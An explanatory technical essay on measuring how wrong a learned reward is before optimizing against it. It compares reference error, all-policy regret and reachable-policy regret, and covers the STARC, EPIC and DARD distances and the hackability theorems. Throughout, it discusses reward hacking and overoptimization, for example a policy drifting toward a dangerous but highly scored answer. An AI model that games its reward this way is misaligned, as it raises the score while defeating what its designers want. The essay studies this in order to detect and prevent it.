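# Measuring reward error over the policies an optimizer will reach

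## Three places to look for error in a learned reward

Reward learning trains an AI system towards a goal that its designers cannot write down exactly. They collect human judgements of the system's behaviour, use them to fit a model that scores behaviour, and then train the system to raise that score. The score only approximates what they want, as do most scores that people write by hand. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of unit tests, which check only part of what makes a program correct. Training a system to raise an imperfect score can therefore make its behaviour worse, which researchers call reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a boat-racing game in which the trained boat went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

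It makes sense, then, to measure how wrong a score is before training on it. The designers have to choose whether to check the score on answers the model already gives, on every way a system could possibly behave, or on the behaviour that the planned training will produce. The same score can look excellent by one of these checks and as bad as possible by another.

### Policies, rewards and regret

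A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt x and the action is an answer y, so the policy π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. When the prompt is fixed, we write π(y).

The true reward r(y) is the quantity that the designers want to maximize, and usually they cannot observe it directly. The proxy reward r̂(y) is the learned or hand-written score that stands in for it. A policy's expected reward is the average over the answers it gives:

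J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y)

Ĵ(π) is the same average with the proxy in place of the true reward. Regret is the true reward lost by using a policy π′ instead of a better policy π, which is J(π) − J(π′).

The best-known way of learning and then maximizing a proxy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it in stages. Developers start by fine-tuning a language model on good answers written by people. Raters then compare pairs of answers. In one comparison the question is who the president of South Africa is, one model names Jacob Zuma, and the rater prefers another model's answer, Cyril Ramaphosa. A reward model learns from many such choices, usually on the assumption that a rater prefers y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Finally, reinforcement learning changes the policy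 so as to maximize

Ĵ(π) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference policy, the model as it was before optimization against the proxy, and τ sets the price of moving away from it. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero when the two policies agree. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* explains that it is also asymmetric, because it severely penalizes actions that the reference policy never takes but doesn't force the new policy to keep taking every action that the reference policy takes.

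Best-of-n is a simpler optimizer that involves no training. It draws n answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, so a larger n means stronger optimization of the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the resulting policy's distance from the reference policy, which gives about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000.

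### The three measures

**Reference error** is the average squared gap between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's own answers:

ε² = E[(r̂(y) − r(y))²], with y drawn from π₀

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, call average squared error under the reference policy arguably the most common way of stating reward mismatch, though they grant that it may not be the tightest. It is practical because developers already have the reference policy, can sample from it as often as they like, and fit the reward model to ratings of such samples. But pairwise comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so an otherwise exact reward model could add 3 to every answer's reward without contradicting any rater's choice. Its error would then be 9, even though it still ranks every policy correctly. Rewards therefore need to be normalized before the error is measured.

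**All-policy regret** is the largest loss that following the proxy can cause when any policy may be chosen:

max J(π) − J(π′), over all pairs of policies with Ĵ(π′) ≥ Ĵ(π)

The formula gives the most true reward that can be lost by switching from π to π′ when the proxy rates π′ at least as high as π. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) aims to bound this loss, scaled by the full range of the true reward, using a distance between reward functions. The reference policy does not appear in the formula.

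**Reachable-policy regret** takes the same maximum over a smaller set:

max J(π) − J(π′), over pairs in P(s) with Ĵ(π′) ≥ Ĵ(π)

P(s) is the set of policies that a specified optimizer produces at every strength up to s when it starts from π₀ and maximizes r̂. For best-of-n, these are the policies for every n from 1 to the chosen value.

The two regrets differ only in the set of policies, but that set can determine whether a proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable relative to a set of policies if the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. They prove that, over all randomized policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders all policies as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Over any finite set of policies, other unhackable pairs of proxy and true reward exist. They left open what happens when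 a proxy undergoes only limited optimization, the case that reachable-policy regret describes.

### One proxy under all three

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt. A is unhelpful, B is sound, and C is dangerous but reads very well.

| Answer | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.0999 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.0001 | −10 | 5 |

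The proxy is exactly right about A and B and wrong about C by 15 points. Since C appears once in 10,000 answers, the reference error is 0.0001 × 15² = 0.0225, or 0.15 after the square root. Other checks on the reference policy's answers also suggest that the proxy is accurate. Its correlation with the true reward is 0.88, and it correctly ranks 99.9% of sampled pairs of differing answers. A tester who samples 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of not seeing C at all, and would then record an error of zero.

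All-policy regret is at the other extreme. A policy that always answers B has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1, while one that always answers C has a true reward of −10 and a proxy reward of 5. The proxy gives the second policy a higher reward, but switching to it from the first lowers the true reward by 11. That is the entire range of the true reward, so no proxy could have a higher regret. A proxy that reversed the sign of the true reward, scoring B at −1 and C at 10, would also have a regret of 11.

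For best-of-n the calculation takes a few steps. The procedure returns C whenever at least one of the n draws is C, which has probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. It returns A only when all n draws are A, with probability 0.9ⁿ. In the remaining cases, with probability 0.9999ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ, it returns B. The expected true reward is therefore

J = (0.9999ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ) − 10(1 − 0.9999ⁿ) = 11(0.9999ⁿ) − 0.9ⁿ − 10

| n | Chance of returning C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | Reachable-policy regret up to n |
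|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.16% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 43 | 0.43% | 1.01 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| 855 | 8.2% | 1.33 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3.53 | −5.95 | 6.90 |

As n grows, the chance of drawing only A shrinks by a tenth with each extra draw and is almost gone after a few dozen. The chance of having drawn C grows by only about a hundredth of a percentage point per draw, but a C that displaces a B lowers the true reward by 11 points. Each extra draw raises the true reward up to n = 43 and lowers it after that. At n = 855 the true reward drops just below its starting value of 0.0989, and at n = 954 it turns negative. The proxy reward rises the whole way, so a developer who watches only the proxy sees steady progress. The stage after n = 43, where more proxy reward brings less true reward, is called overoptimization. Gao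 and colleagues observed the same rise and fall in true reward in experiments with real reward models.

In KL terms the distances are modest. Best-of-43 lies 2.2 nats from the reference policy and best-of-10,000 lies 6.0. (The standard formula would give 2.8 and 8.2, because it assumes that no two answers tie, and with only three answers most draws do.)

The same proxy has a reference error of 0.0225, an all-policy regret of 11, and a reachable-policy regret anywhere from 0 to nearly 7, depending on n. All of these figures are correct, but they suit different uses. Someone who wants to grade the model as it stands can rely on the reference error, since the model's average reward is 0.1004 under the proxy and 0.0989 in truth. Someone who will hand the proxy to unknown users with unknown optimizers has good reason to care about the all-policy regret. Skalse and colleagues defend their strict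 definition on similar grounds, arguing that reinforcement learning is hard to predict and can jump suddenly to new behaviour. A team that has settled on best-of-16 can go ahead, because it will raise the true reward from 0.10 to 0.80 even though the proxy is as bad as possible by the all-policy measure.

Where trouble starts also depends on the policy used for comparison. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) require a proxy to correlate with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour, and they define hacking as optimization that brings the true reward below what the base policy achieved. By that standard the A/B/C proxy easily qualifies, and best-of-n starts hacking it at n = 855. Reachable-policy regret is already above zero at n = 44, because a weaker setting of the same optimizer would have done better. Huang and colleagues compare with a fixed good policy. If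 that policy always answers B, the regret is 0.90 before any optimization, 0.06 at n = 43 and 6.95 at n = 10,000. Laidlaw's threshold seems the most natural one for deciding whether optimization was worth doing, but it would accept best-of-800, even though best-of-43 achieves a much higher true reward and needs fewer samples.

### Why the target moves

Best-of-n can multiply the probability of an answer by at most n, but other optimizers have no such limit. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) starts from the policy that exactly maximizes the KL-penalized RLHF objective. That policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer y by e raised to the power r̂(y)/τ, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With the A/B/C proxy, its true reward peaks at 0.15, near τ = 1.4, whereas best-of-n reached 0.94 with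 the same proxy and starting model. At that peak, the policy gives B less than twice as often as the starting model does, and C 32 times as often. At τ = 0.5 it answers C 57% of the time, and its true reward is −5.5.

Yet a training run may never find C. Policy-gradient methods, the usual algorithms for the reinforcement-learning stage, improve a policy in small steps. Shang and colleagues show that in a simple case (one prompt, exact gradients, unrelated answers) the push on an answer equals its current probability times how far its proxy reward exceeds the average. At the start the push is about 0.09 for B and 0.0005 for C, a ratio of roughly 180 to 1, so the early steps favour B. They also prove that wrong rewards on sufficiently improbable answers leave the trained policy almost unchanged, and they class such errors as benign. The guarantee covers a limited training time, and the probability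 threshold shrinks exponentially as that time grows. Whether the error on C is harmless or ruinous therefore depends on the optimizer and how long it runs, and can't be determined by inspecting the proxy alone.

Which answers matter also depends on the proxy. Suppose the reward model gives C a score of 0.5 instead of 5. Its error on C is still more than ten points, but B now outranks C, so best-of-n returns C only when a batch contains C but no B, which happens less than 0.04% of the time at any n. Alternatively, the reward model could score C correctly but give A 0.158 instead of 0, a small error on a very common answer.

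| Proxy | Reference error | All-policy regret | Reachable-policy regret, best-of-n up to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C scored 5 | 0.0225 | 11 | 6.90 |
| C scored 0.5 | 0.0110 | 10.5 | 0 |
| A scored 0.158, C correct | 0.0225 | 0.16 | 0 |

The top and bottom rows have the same reference error, but only one of them leads to disaster. The middle row has nearly the maximum all-policy regret because the proxy gives "always C" the same score as a coin flip between A and B, but best-of-n never gets close to "always C". The difference between the top and middle rows is whether the proxy ranks C above B, which determines how often the optimized policy gives C and therefore how much accuracy on C matters.

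Ordinary prediction problems usually lack this circularity. A medical classifier may be used on different patients at a new hospital, but its mistakes don't cause that difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the reward-model case as related to this problem, called covariate shift, and defines a generalization gap between a reward model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on the optimized policy's answers. The comparison is useful but understates the difficulty, because optimizing a policy against the scores being tested pushes it toward answers whose scores are too high. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes how an error that is rare under the base model can become common in this way. Higuchi and colleagues conclude that a small prediction error under the reference policy does not by itself control the resulting policy's value.

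Nobody can therefore assemble the right test set before choosing the proxy, and a repaired proxy needs a new test set. If the designers correct the score of C, the optimizer will favour whichever answer now has the highest score, and the old samples may contain few examples of it. The direct remedy is to run the optimizer and examine its outputs. Skalse and colleagues object in *STARC* that this takes a lot of resources and mixes up faults of the reward with faults of the optimizer. The second objection is weaker when the aim is to predict the result of one particular training run, because the optimizer's faults affect that result. The first objection still holds, because someone has to determine the true reward of the new answers.

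An answer key sometimes makes it easy to measure reward error on the policy's own answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports such a check on the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, with 25,600 of the model's answers marked as it changed over each training run. The average proxy reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the policy had not found answers that the reward systematically scored too high. This is good evidence only about those 100 steps. On the A/B/C proxy, the same check would show the proxy too high by 0.06 at n = 43 and by 9.5 at n = 10,000.

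## Measures that cover every possible policy

All-policy regret is a maximum over every pair of policies, so it is hard to calculate directly outside toy problems. Researchers have therefore looked for a distance between reward functions that is easier to compute and rises and falls with the regret. A proxy close to the true reward by this distance would then be safe to maximize by any method.

### Why ordinary distance misleads

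The obvious candidate is Euclidean (L2) distance, which treats each reward function as a list of numbers and takes the square root of the summed squared differences. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues point out that this distance can be large between rewards that rank policies the same way and small between rewards that rank them in opposite orders. In the three-answer example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and −10. Doubling them gives 0, 2 and −20, which is about 10 away from the original but ranks every policy the same way. If the true rewards are instead divided by 100, they are only 0.2 away from their own negatives, which reverse the order of every pair of policies that isn't tied.

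Tasks with many steps bring a further difficulty. A robot moves through a series of states, and its reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. Each step's reward counts for γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ is a number below 1, and J(π) becomes the expected discounted total. Researchers call this setting a Markov decision process, or MDP. In an MDP, designers can add enormous amounts to a reward without changing which policies are better. They pick any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and set

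R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. Suppose γ is 0.9, the kitchen has a potential of 100 and every other room has a potential of 0. The robot gets a bonus of 90 for entering the kitchen. If it leaves on the next step, it loses 100, which discounting reduces to 90, so the visit adds nothing to its total reward. If it stays forever, it loses 10 per step, and those penalties also add up to 90 when discounted back to the moment it entered. Over a whole run, the discounted shaping rewards add up to minus the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

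Designers can also move reward between the possible results of an action. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 2 for one state and 0 for the other has the same expected value as a reward of 1 for both. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, and it includes any change to the reward for transitions that never happen. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use their earlier result that two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ only by positive rescaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution. A good distance between reward functions therefore has to ignore these three kinds of change and count all others.

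### Canonicalize, normalize, measure

STARC, short for standardised reward comparison, is a family of distances that do this in three steps.

To canonicalize a reward is to replace it with one fixed representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution. One way to do it starts from any fixed policy π, such as acting at random. Let V(s) be the discounted reward that π can expect from state s onwards. The representative is then

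c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where the average E runs over the next states S′ that the action can lead to. Averaging over S′ removes any redistribution. Shaping drops out because adding a potential Φ lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s), so the changes in the two V terms cancel the two Φ terms. Skalse and colleagues call this formula value-adjusted levelling, or VAL.

Normalization divides the representative by its size, so that rescaling the original reward has no effect. The size can be its ordinary length or the gap between the best and worst policies' values. A representative that is zero everywhere is left unchanged. The last step measures the distance between the two normalized rewards, using any metric that stays within constant factors of a norm (a standard mathematical measure of length).

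Skalse and Abate use a particularly simple member of the family. For each reward, they choose the representative with the smallest L2 length and divide it by that length. They then take half the L2 distance between the two results, which gives a value between 0 and 1. Unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same return, this value equals the sine of half the angle between the two representatives, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions.

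Measuring an angle makes sense because a policy's value is linear in its visit counts, which are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The value is the sum of each visit count times the corresponding reward, so a reward function has a single direction of steepest improvement in the space of visit counts. If the proxy's direction is close to the true reward's, no step that raises the proxy can lower the true reward by much, but at a wide angle some steps raise one and lower the other substantially.

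### Soundness and completeness

Write d for the distance and range(J) for the true reward of the best policy minus that of the worst. A distance is sound if there is a constant U, the same for all pairs of reward functions, such that

J(π) − J(π′) ≤ U · range(J) · d(r, r̂) whenever Ĵ(π′) ≥ Ĵ(π)

It is complete if there is a positive constant L such that at least one pair of policies with Ĵ(π′) ≥ Ĵ(π) satisfies

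J(π) − J(π′) ≥ L · range(J) · d(r, r̂)

The definition of completeness also requires two rewards that are both constant across policies to be at distance zero. Soundness means that a small distance is enough to guarantee a small regret, and completeness means that a small regret is impossible at a large distance. Together they squeeze all-policy regret between two multiples of the distance:

L · d ≤ (all-policy regret) / range(J) ≤ U · d

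Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete, and that any two distances with both properties are equivalent up to constants. For the second result, suppose d₁ is complete and d₂ is sound. Then L₁d₁ is at most the regret as a share of the range, which is at most U₂d₂. So d₁ is at most (U₂/L₁)d₂, and swapping the labels gives the bound in the other direction.

They conclude that this essentially settles how to measure the distance between reward functions. That seems true for the worst case, since a better distance with the same guarantees could improve only the constants. The constants may still matter a great deal. The theorem proves that U and L exist for each environment but doesn't prove that they are close together, and a large U permits a large loss even at a small distance.

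### How EPIC and DARD fall short

The best-known earlier distance is EPIC, or Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues designed it in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) to compare rewards without training a policy. EPIC cancels potential shaping by adding and subtracting average rewards over randomly drawn states and actions. It then calculates √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that scale, constant shifts and shaping don't affect the result.

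Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on what happens when someone uses the best policy for the proxy instead of the best policy for the true reward R. The loss is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the L2 size of the true reward. K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the two optimal policies. If one of them makes some transition 50 times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution, K is at least 50.

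Skalse and colleagues extend this kind of bound from optimal policies to all pairs of policies, but they argue that it compares the loss with the wrong quantity. A reward can have a huge L2 norm even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same return, so a loss that is tiny relative to ‖R‖ can be the entire difference between them. Their proof that EPIC is not sound relies on this. It scales down a reward and its negative, then adds to both a large reward that makes no difference to any policy in the given environment, such as one paid only on impossible transitions. EPIC removes shaping but not S′-redistribution, so the added reward remains and dominates the comparison. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is then close to zero, although a policy that is best for one is worst for the other.

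EPIC isn't complete either. Suppose two reward functions are nonzero only for one action in one state. The first gives 1 if the robot stays where it is and a small positive amount if it moves to the neighboring state, and the second swaps these amounts. In any environment, both give that action a positive expected reward and everything else zero, so they rank all policies identically, but the EPIC distance between them is above zero.

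Gleave and colleagues accept that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, because no distance can give one that holds in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same and regret is zero, however different the rewards are. STARC avoids this problem by taking the environment as given, which makes it the better tool when the environment is known. EPIC was built for comparisons that carry over to unseen environments.

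A later distance, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), does use the environment's transition probabilities. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. DARD therefore averages over next states that the environment can actually produce. Skalse and colleagues reply that nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD, and that one of its terms still depends on impossible transitions. In their counterexample, an agent moves through three states in a fixed cycle, whatever actions it takes. Two rewards are zero on the cycle and differ only on transitions that never occur. Every policy gets zero return under both rewards, but the DARD distance between the rewards is positive, so DARD is not complete.

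The objection behind DARD partly applies to any measure that covers every possible policy. Excluding impossible transitions still leaves many possible ones that the training data never contained. STARC has to include a learned reward's values on those transitions, however arbitrary, because some policy could reach them.

### A test on random environments

Skalse and colleagues compared these distances on small, randomly generated MDPs with 32 states, 4 actions and a γ of 0.95. They drew pairs of random rewards and often rescaled, shifted or shaped them. Two rewards drawn independently are nearly always about equally far apart, so the researchers also generated 16 steps along the line from each reward to its partner to get close pairs as well as distant ones. They then calculated how strongly each of 223 measures correlated with regret across all 49,152 pairs.

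| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| Plain L2 | 0.304 |
| L2 after VAL, without normalizing | 0.146 |
| L2 after normalizing, without canonicalizing | 0.618 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC (VAL, with L2 for size and distance) | 0.856 |
| STARC (VAL, with L1 for size and distance) | 0.873 |

L1 adds up absolute values instead of squares. Leaving out either of the first two steps made the measure much worse. Normalizing mattered most, which is unsurprising because the experiment often rescaled rewards at random.

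The advantage over the older distances depends partly on the choice of norm. VAL did better than EPIC's canonicalization in 40 of 42 combinations of norms. But the best variant of DARD reached 0.861, slightly above STARC with L2. The highest score, 0.876, came from a measure that isn't a STARC distance, because it removes shaping but not redistribution.

A larger limitation is that the experiment measured regret with optimal policies only. The researchers computed the best policy for each reward in a pair, worked out how much each reward loses when the other's best policy replaces its own, and averaged the two losses as shares of the available range. Although the theorems cover all pairs of policies, the correlations apply only to an optimizer that reaches the best policy and provide no evidence about one that stops early. The rewards were also random tables of numbers, and their errors may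 be very different from those of a model trained on human judgements.

Calculating a STARC distance is harder outside small MDPs. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states, the researchers estimated the distance by sampling, on a scale from 0 to 2. A shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. These estimates are in the right order, which is enough for ranking proxies, but they are too inaccurate to support a safety guarantee. The problem is much worse for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and a uniform sample of them would be almost entirely gibberish.

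### The A/B/C proxy is nearly the opposite of the truth

The three-answer example is small enough to work out by hand. With one prompt and one answer there are no later states, so canonicalizing just means subtracting the average over the three answers. The true rewards (0, 1, −10) average −3 and become (3, 4, −7). The proxy rewards (0, 1, 5) average 2 and become (−2, −1, 3). Multiplying matching entries and adding gives −31, and the two lengths are √74 and √14. The cosine of the angle between them is

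−31 / √(74 × 14) ≈ −0.96

That is an angle of about 164 degrees and a STARC distance of 0.99, where 1 means exact opposites. Yet best-of-43 with this proxy raises the true reward from 0.10 to 0.94, where the maximum is 1.

The same calculation for the other two proxies from that example shows what the distance tracks and what it misses.

| Proxy | Cosine | STARC distance | All-policy regret, share of range | Reachable-policy regret, best-of-n up to 10,000 |
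|---|---|---|---|---|
| C scored 5 | −0.96 | 0.99 | 100% | 6.90 |
| C scored 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 95% | 0 |
| A scored 0.158, C correct | 0.9999 | 0.007 | 1.4% | 0 |

The distance orders these proxies by all-policy regret, and the regret is always between 1 and 2.2 times the distance. It doesn't single out the one proxy that fails under best-of-n, because the middle proxy is also far from the true reward. The top proxy's regret is the whole range, so any sound distance with soundness constant U must place it at least 1/U from the true reward.

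In this one-step problem, EPIC is the correlation distance over whatever mix of answers the tester chooses. If the tester weights the three answers equally, the distance for the top proxy is 0.99, the same as STARC. If the tester weights them by how often the reference policy gives them, the correlation is 0.88 and the distance falls to 0.24, because C gets almost no weight. But the best policy for the proxy always answers C, which the reference policy does once in 10,000 times, so K in the regret bound rises from 3 to 10,000 and the bound becomes almost worthless.

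### Hackability, the yes-or-no version

Before STARC, Skalse and colleagues had asked in 2022 for something stricter than a small distance: a proxy that never gets the order wrong at all. In symbols, a proxy is hackable if the set of policies contains π and π′ with

J(π) < J(π′) and Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π′)

An unhackable proxy may rate two policies equally even when the true reward rates one higher. A proxy that rates every policy equally is also unhackable, but trivially, because it leaves nothing to optimize.

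Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy assigns 1 each to the attic and the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen. If the robot simply picks a set of rooms, this proxy is unhackable, because leaving the kitchen dirty can at most cancel the gain from cleaning one more of the other rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth more to the owner.

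A robot that can act at random could toss a coin and clean just the attic on heads and nothing on tails. The owner gets 0.5 on average from this policy and 1 from always cleaning just the kitchen. The proxy that ignores only the kitchen gives the coin-toss policy 0.5 on average and the kitchen policy 0, which reverses the owner's ranking. So this proxy is hackable once the robot can mix policies, even though it was safe over a short list of fixed ones.

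The theorem about all randomized policies is a special case of a broader theorem by Skalse and colleagues. If a set of policies contains an open set, any non-trivial proxy that is unhackable with respect to a non-trivial true reward must rank all the policies in the full set exactly as the true reward does. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set.

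The proof relies on value being linear in visit counts, which for a single prompt are the answer probabilities. For any policy in the open set, all policies with the same true reward lie on a flat surface through it, and all policies with the same proxy reward lie on another. If the two surfaces differ, they cross and divide the neighbourhood into four wedges. In one wedge, the true reward is higher than at the original policy and the proxy reward is lower, so any policy there forms a hackable pair with the original. An unhackable proxy must therefore have the same surface as the true reward.

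Because of linearity, this conclusion also holds outside the neighbourhood. Take any two policies that tie under the true reward, and shrink their differences from the central policy until both fit inside the open set. The shrunken policies must tie under the proxy, so the original two must as well. A proxy with all the same ties as the true reward must rank policies in either the same order or exactly the reverse order, and the reverse order is hackable.

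### Small neighbourhoods don't help

Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies when bad policies are ruled out. Consider all policies within some ε of the best achievable reward. Start with an optimal policy and make it very slightly random. If the change is small enough, this policy and all its close neighbours are still within ε of the best, so the set contains an open set and the theorem applies. The theorem also applies to the set of nearly deterministic policies.

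The same is true of a KL budget, the usual way of keeping a language model close to where it started. Suppose that the reference policy π₀ gives every answer some positive probability. The KL divergence from π₀ is zero at π₀ and changes continuously around it, so any budget above zero includes all policies close enough to π₀, and these form an open set. Language models normally give every answer positive probability, because the softmax function that produces their probabilities never gives exactly zero. If π₀ does give some answers zero probability, so must every policy within the budget, and the argument applies to the remaining answers.

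The most accurate proxy in the table above misranks two policies that are only 0.00003 nats apart. When the probabilities of A, B and C change from the reference policy's 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001 to 0.899, 0.10082 and 0.00018, the true reward rises by 0.00012 but the proxy reward falls by 0.00004.

So the near-perfect proxy is hackable within almost any KL budget, just like the proxy that scores C at 5. A yes-or-no test puts the two in the same class, even though following the first can reduce true reward by at most 0.16 under any policy, while following the second can reduce it by 11.

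### The finite exception and its correction

The theorem doesn't apply to a finite list of policies, because such a list has no volume. Skalse and colleagues argue that a finite list always allows an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. To find one, they gradually change the true reward into its negative. Every strict preference between policies must eventually reverse, and it must become a tie before it does. The reward function at the first new tie can serve as the proxy, since it ties policies that the true reward ranks differently but doesn't reverse the order of any pair.

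The original theorem required only that the list contain two policies with different visit counts, which is not enough. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the theorem fails when all the visit counts lie on a single line. Every difference in value is then a multiple of one number, so the first tie makes all the policies tie and the proxy becomes trivial. The simplest case is a list of two policies, since two points always lie on a line. A proxy can rank them correctly, rank them backwards or rate them equally, and none of these is a non-trivial, unhackable alternative to the true reward. The theorem also fails for some longer lists, such as three versions of a model that refuse 10%, 20% and 30% of requests but are otherwise the same. The corrected theorem requires that the visit counts not all lie on one line.

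The paper treats this as a minor oversight, and the original proof works once the condition is added. The paper also proves the open-set theorem in a different way, by comparing the directions in which two value functions increase. This second proof makes an error in the main negative result unlikely.

The finite exception guarantees only that some safe proxy exists for a given list of policies. There is no particular reason to expect a reward model trained on human comparisons to be one. A proxy that is safe for one list can also become unsafe when policies are added, as happened when the cleaning robot was allowed to toss a coin.

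### Measuring how much is lost

Restricting the policies is still the right idea, but it needs to be combined with a measure of how much true reward a wrong ranking can lose. If the restricted set has any volume, practically every learned proxy is hackable over it, so finding that a proxy is hackable is uninformative. The amount of true reward that can be lost does change as the set shrinks.

Skalse and colleagues, who proved these results, have asked for measures of this kind themselves. They called their 2022 definition arguably too strict and suggested counting a reversal only when the true rewards differ by more than some ε. They also proposed measuring hackability in proportion to the probability that an optimizer meets the policies concerned, because some reversals hardly matter. A robot learning to wash dishes, for example, is very unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change,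 so it does little harm if the proxy undervalues one. They worry more about simple behaviour with a high true reward and a low proxy reward, because it can appear early in training and make the proxy look trustworthy before further optimization drives the true reward down. *STARC* likewise describes its definition of regret as fairly strong and suggests that a weaker criterion might allow more permissive distances.

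*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which studies learned models of an environment's transitions, calls its yes-or-no definition restrictive and adds a graded one. The graded definition counts a disagreement about two policies only if each model prefers a different policy by more than ε. If it were applied directly to rewards, doubling the proxy's scores could turn a harmless disagreement into a serious one, even though the proxy's scale is often arbitrary. Skalse and colleagues suggested in 2022 putting the threshold on the true reward alone, which avoids this problem.

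### When the worst case is the right case

All-policy measures are still useful. A small STARC distance gives a guarantee for every present or future optimizer, at every strength, in the environment concerned, which a test of one trained policy can't do. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an agent that can reach three places. The user likes the first best and the third least, but the learned reward ranks the third above the second. The trained agent goes to the first place and passes every test. If that place later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to the one the user likes least. Comparing the reward functions directly would have revealed the mistake beforehand.

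EPIC's bound holds under different transition dynamics, provided that the coverage distribution includes the transitions that matter, but a STARC distance is specific to one environment and has to be recalculated for another. Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a serious limitation, because a tester can use the new environment's transitions.

All these distances require a true reward to compare with, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. As a partial remedy, Gleave and colleagues suggest putting extra effort into one very accurate stand-in and measuring other proxies against it. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, a proxy within 0.1 of the stand-in is within 0.15 of the true reward.

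Theorists don't need to measure the true reward, because they reason about all possible ones. Skalse and Abate use STARC distances to study systems that infer a person's goals from behaviour, and find that a slightly wrong assumption about how people choose can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends that analysis and stresses that whether such an error matters depends on what the reward is used for. A wrong reward that helps a system imitate the person is good enough if imitation is the only goal, but not if the goal is to learn the person's real preferences.

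## What each optimizer can reach

Unlike the all-policy measures, reachable-policy regret has the advantage of leaving out behaviour that training will never produce. However, it requires an exact definition of which policies are reachable. That definition can be based on a limit on distance, the optimizer's objective, or the steps the optimizer actually takes. The choice of definition can change whether the same proxy appears to have a problem.

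### Three versions of the regret

All three versions keep the formula for reachable-policy regret and differ only in the set of policies it covers.

Worst-in-budget regret uses every policy within a KL budget of k nats:

{π : KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ k}

It tells designers how much they could lose if they know nothing about the optimizer except that it stays within the budget.

Proxy-maximizing regret uses a much smaller set, which contains only the policy with the highest proxy reward within each budget from 0 to k. Designers can use it to see what happens if the optimizer maximizes proxy reward perfectly. Proxy reward never falls as the budget grows, so this regret is the largest drop in true reward between a smaller budget and a larger one.

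Algorithm-specific regret uses the policies π₀, π₁, …, π_T that a particular training run passes through. Reinforcement learning samples its prompts and answers at random, so two runs of the same recipe take different paths. The measure is therefore an average over random seeds:

E over seeds [max J(πᵢ) − J(πⱼ), over steps i and j with Ĵ(πⱼ) ≥ Ĵ(πᵢ)]

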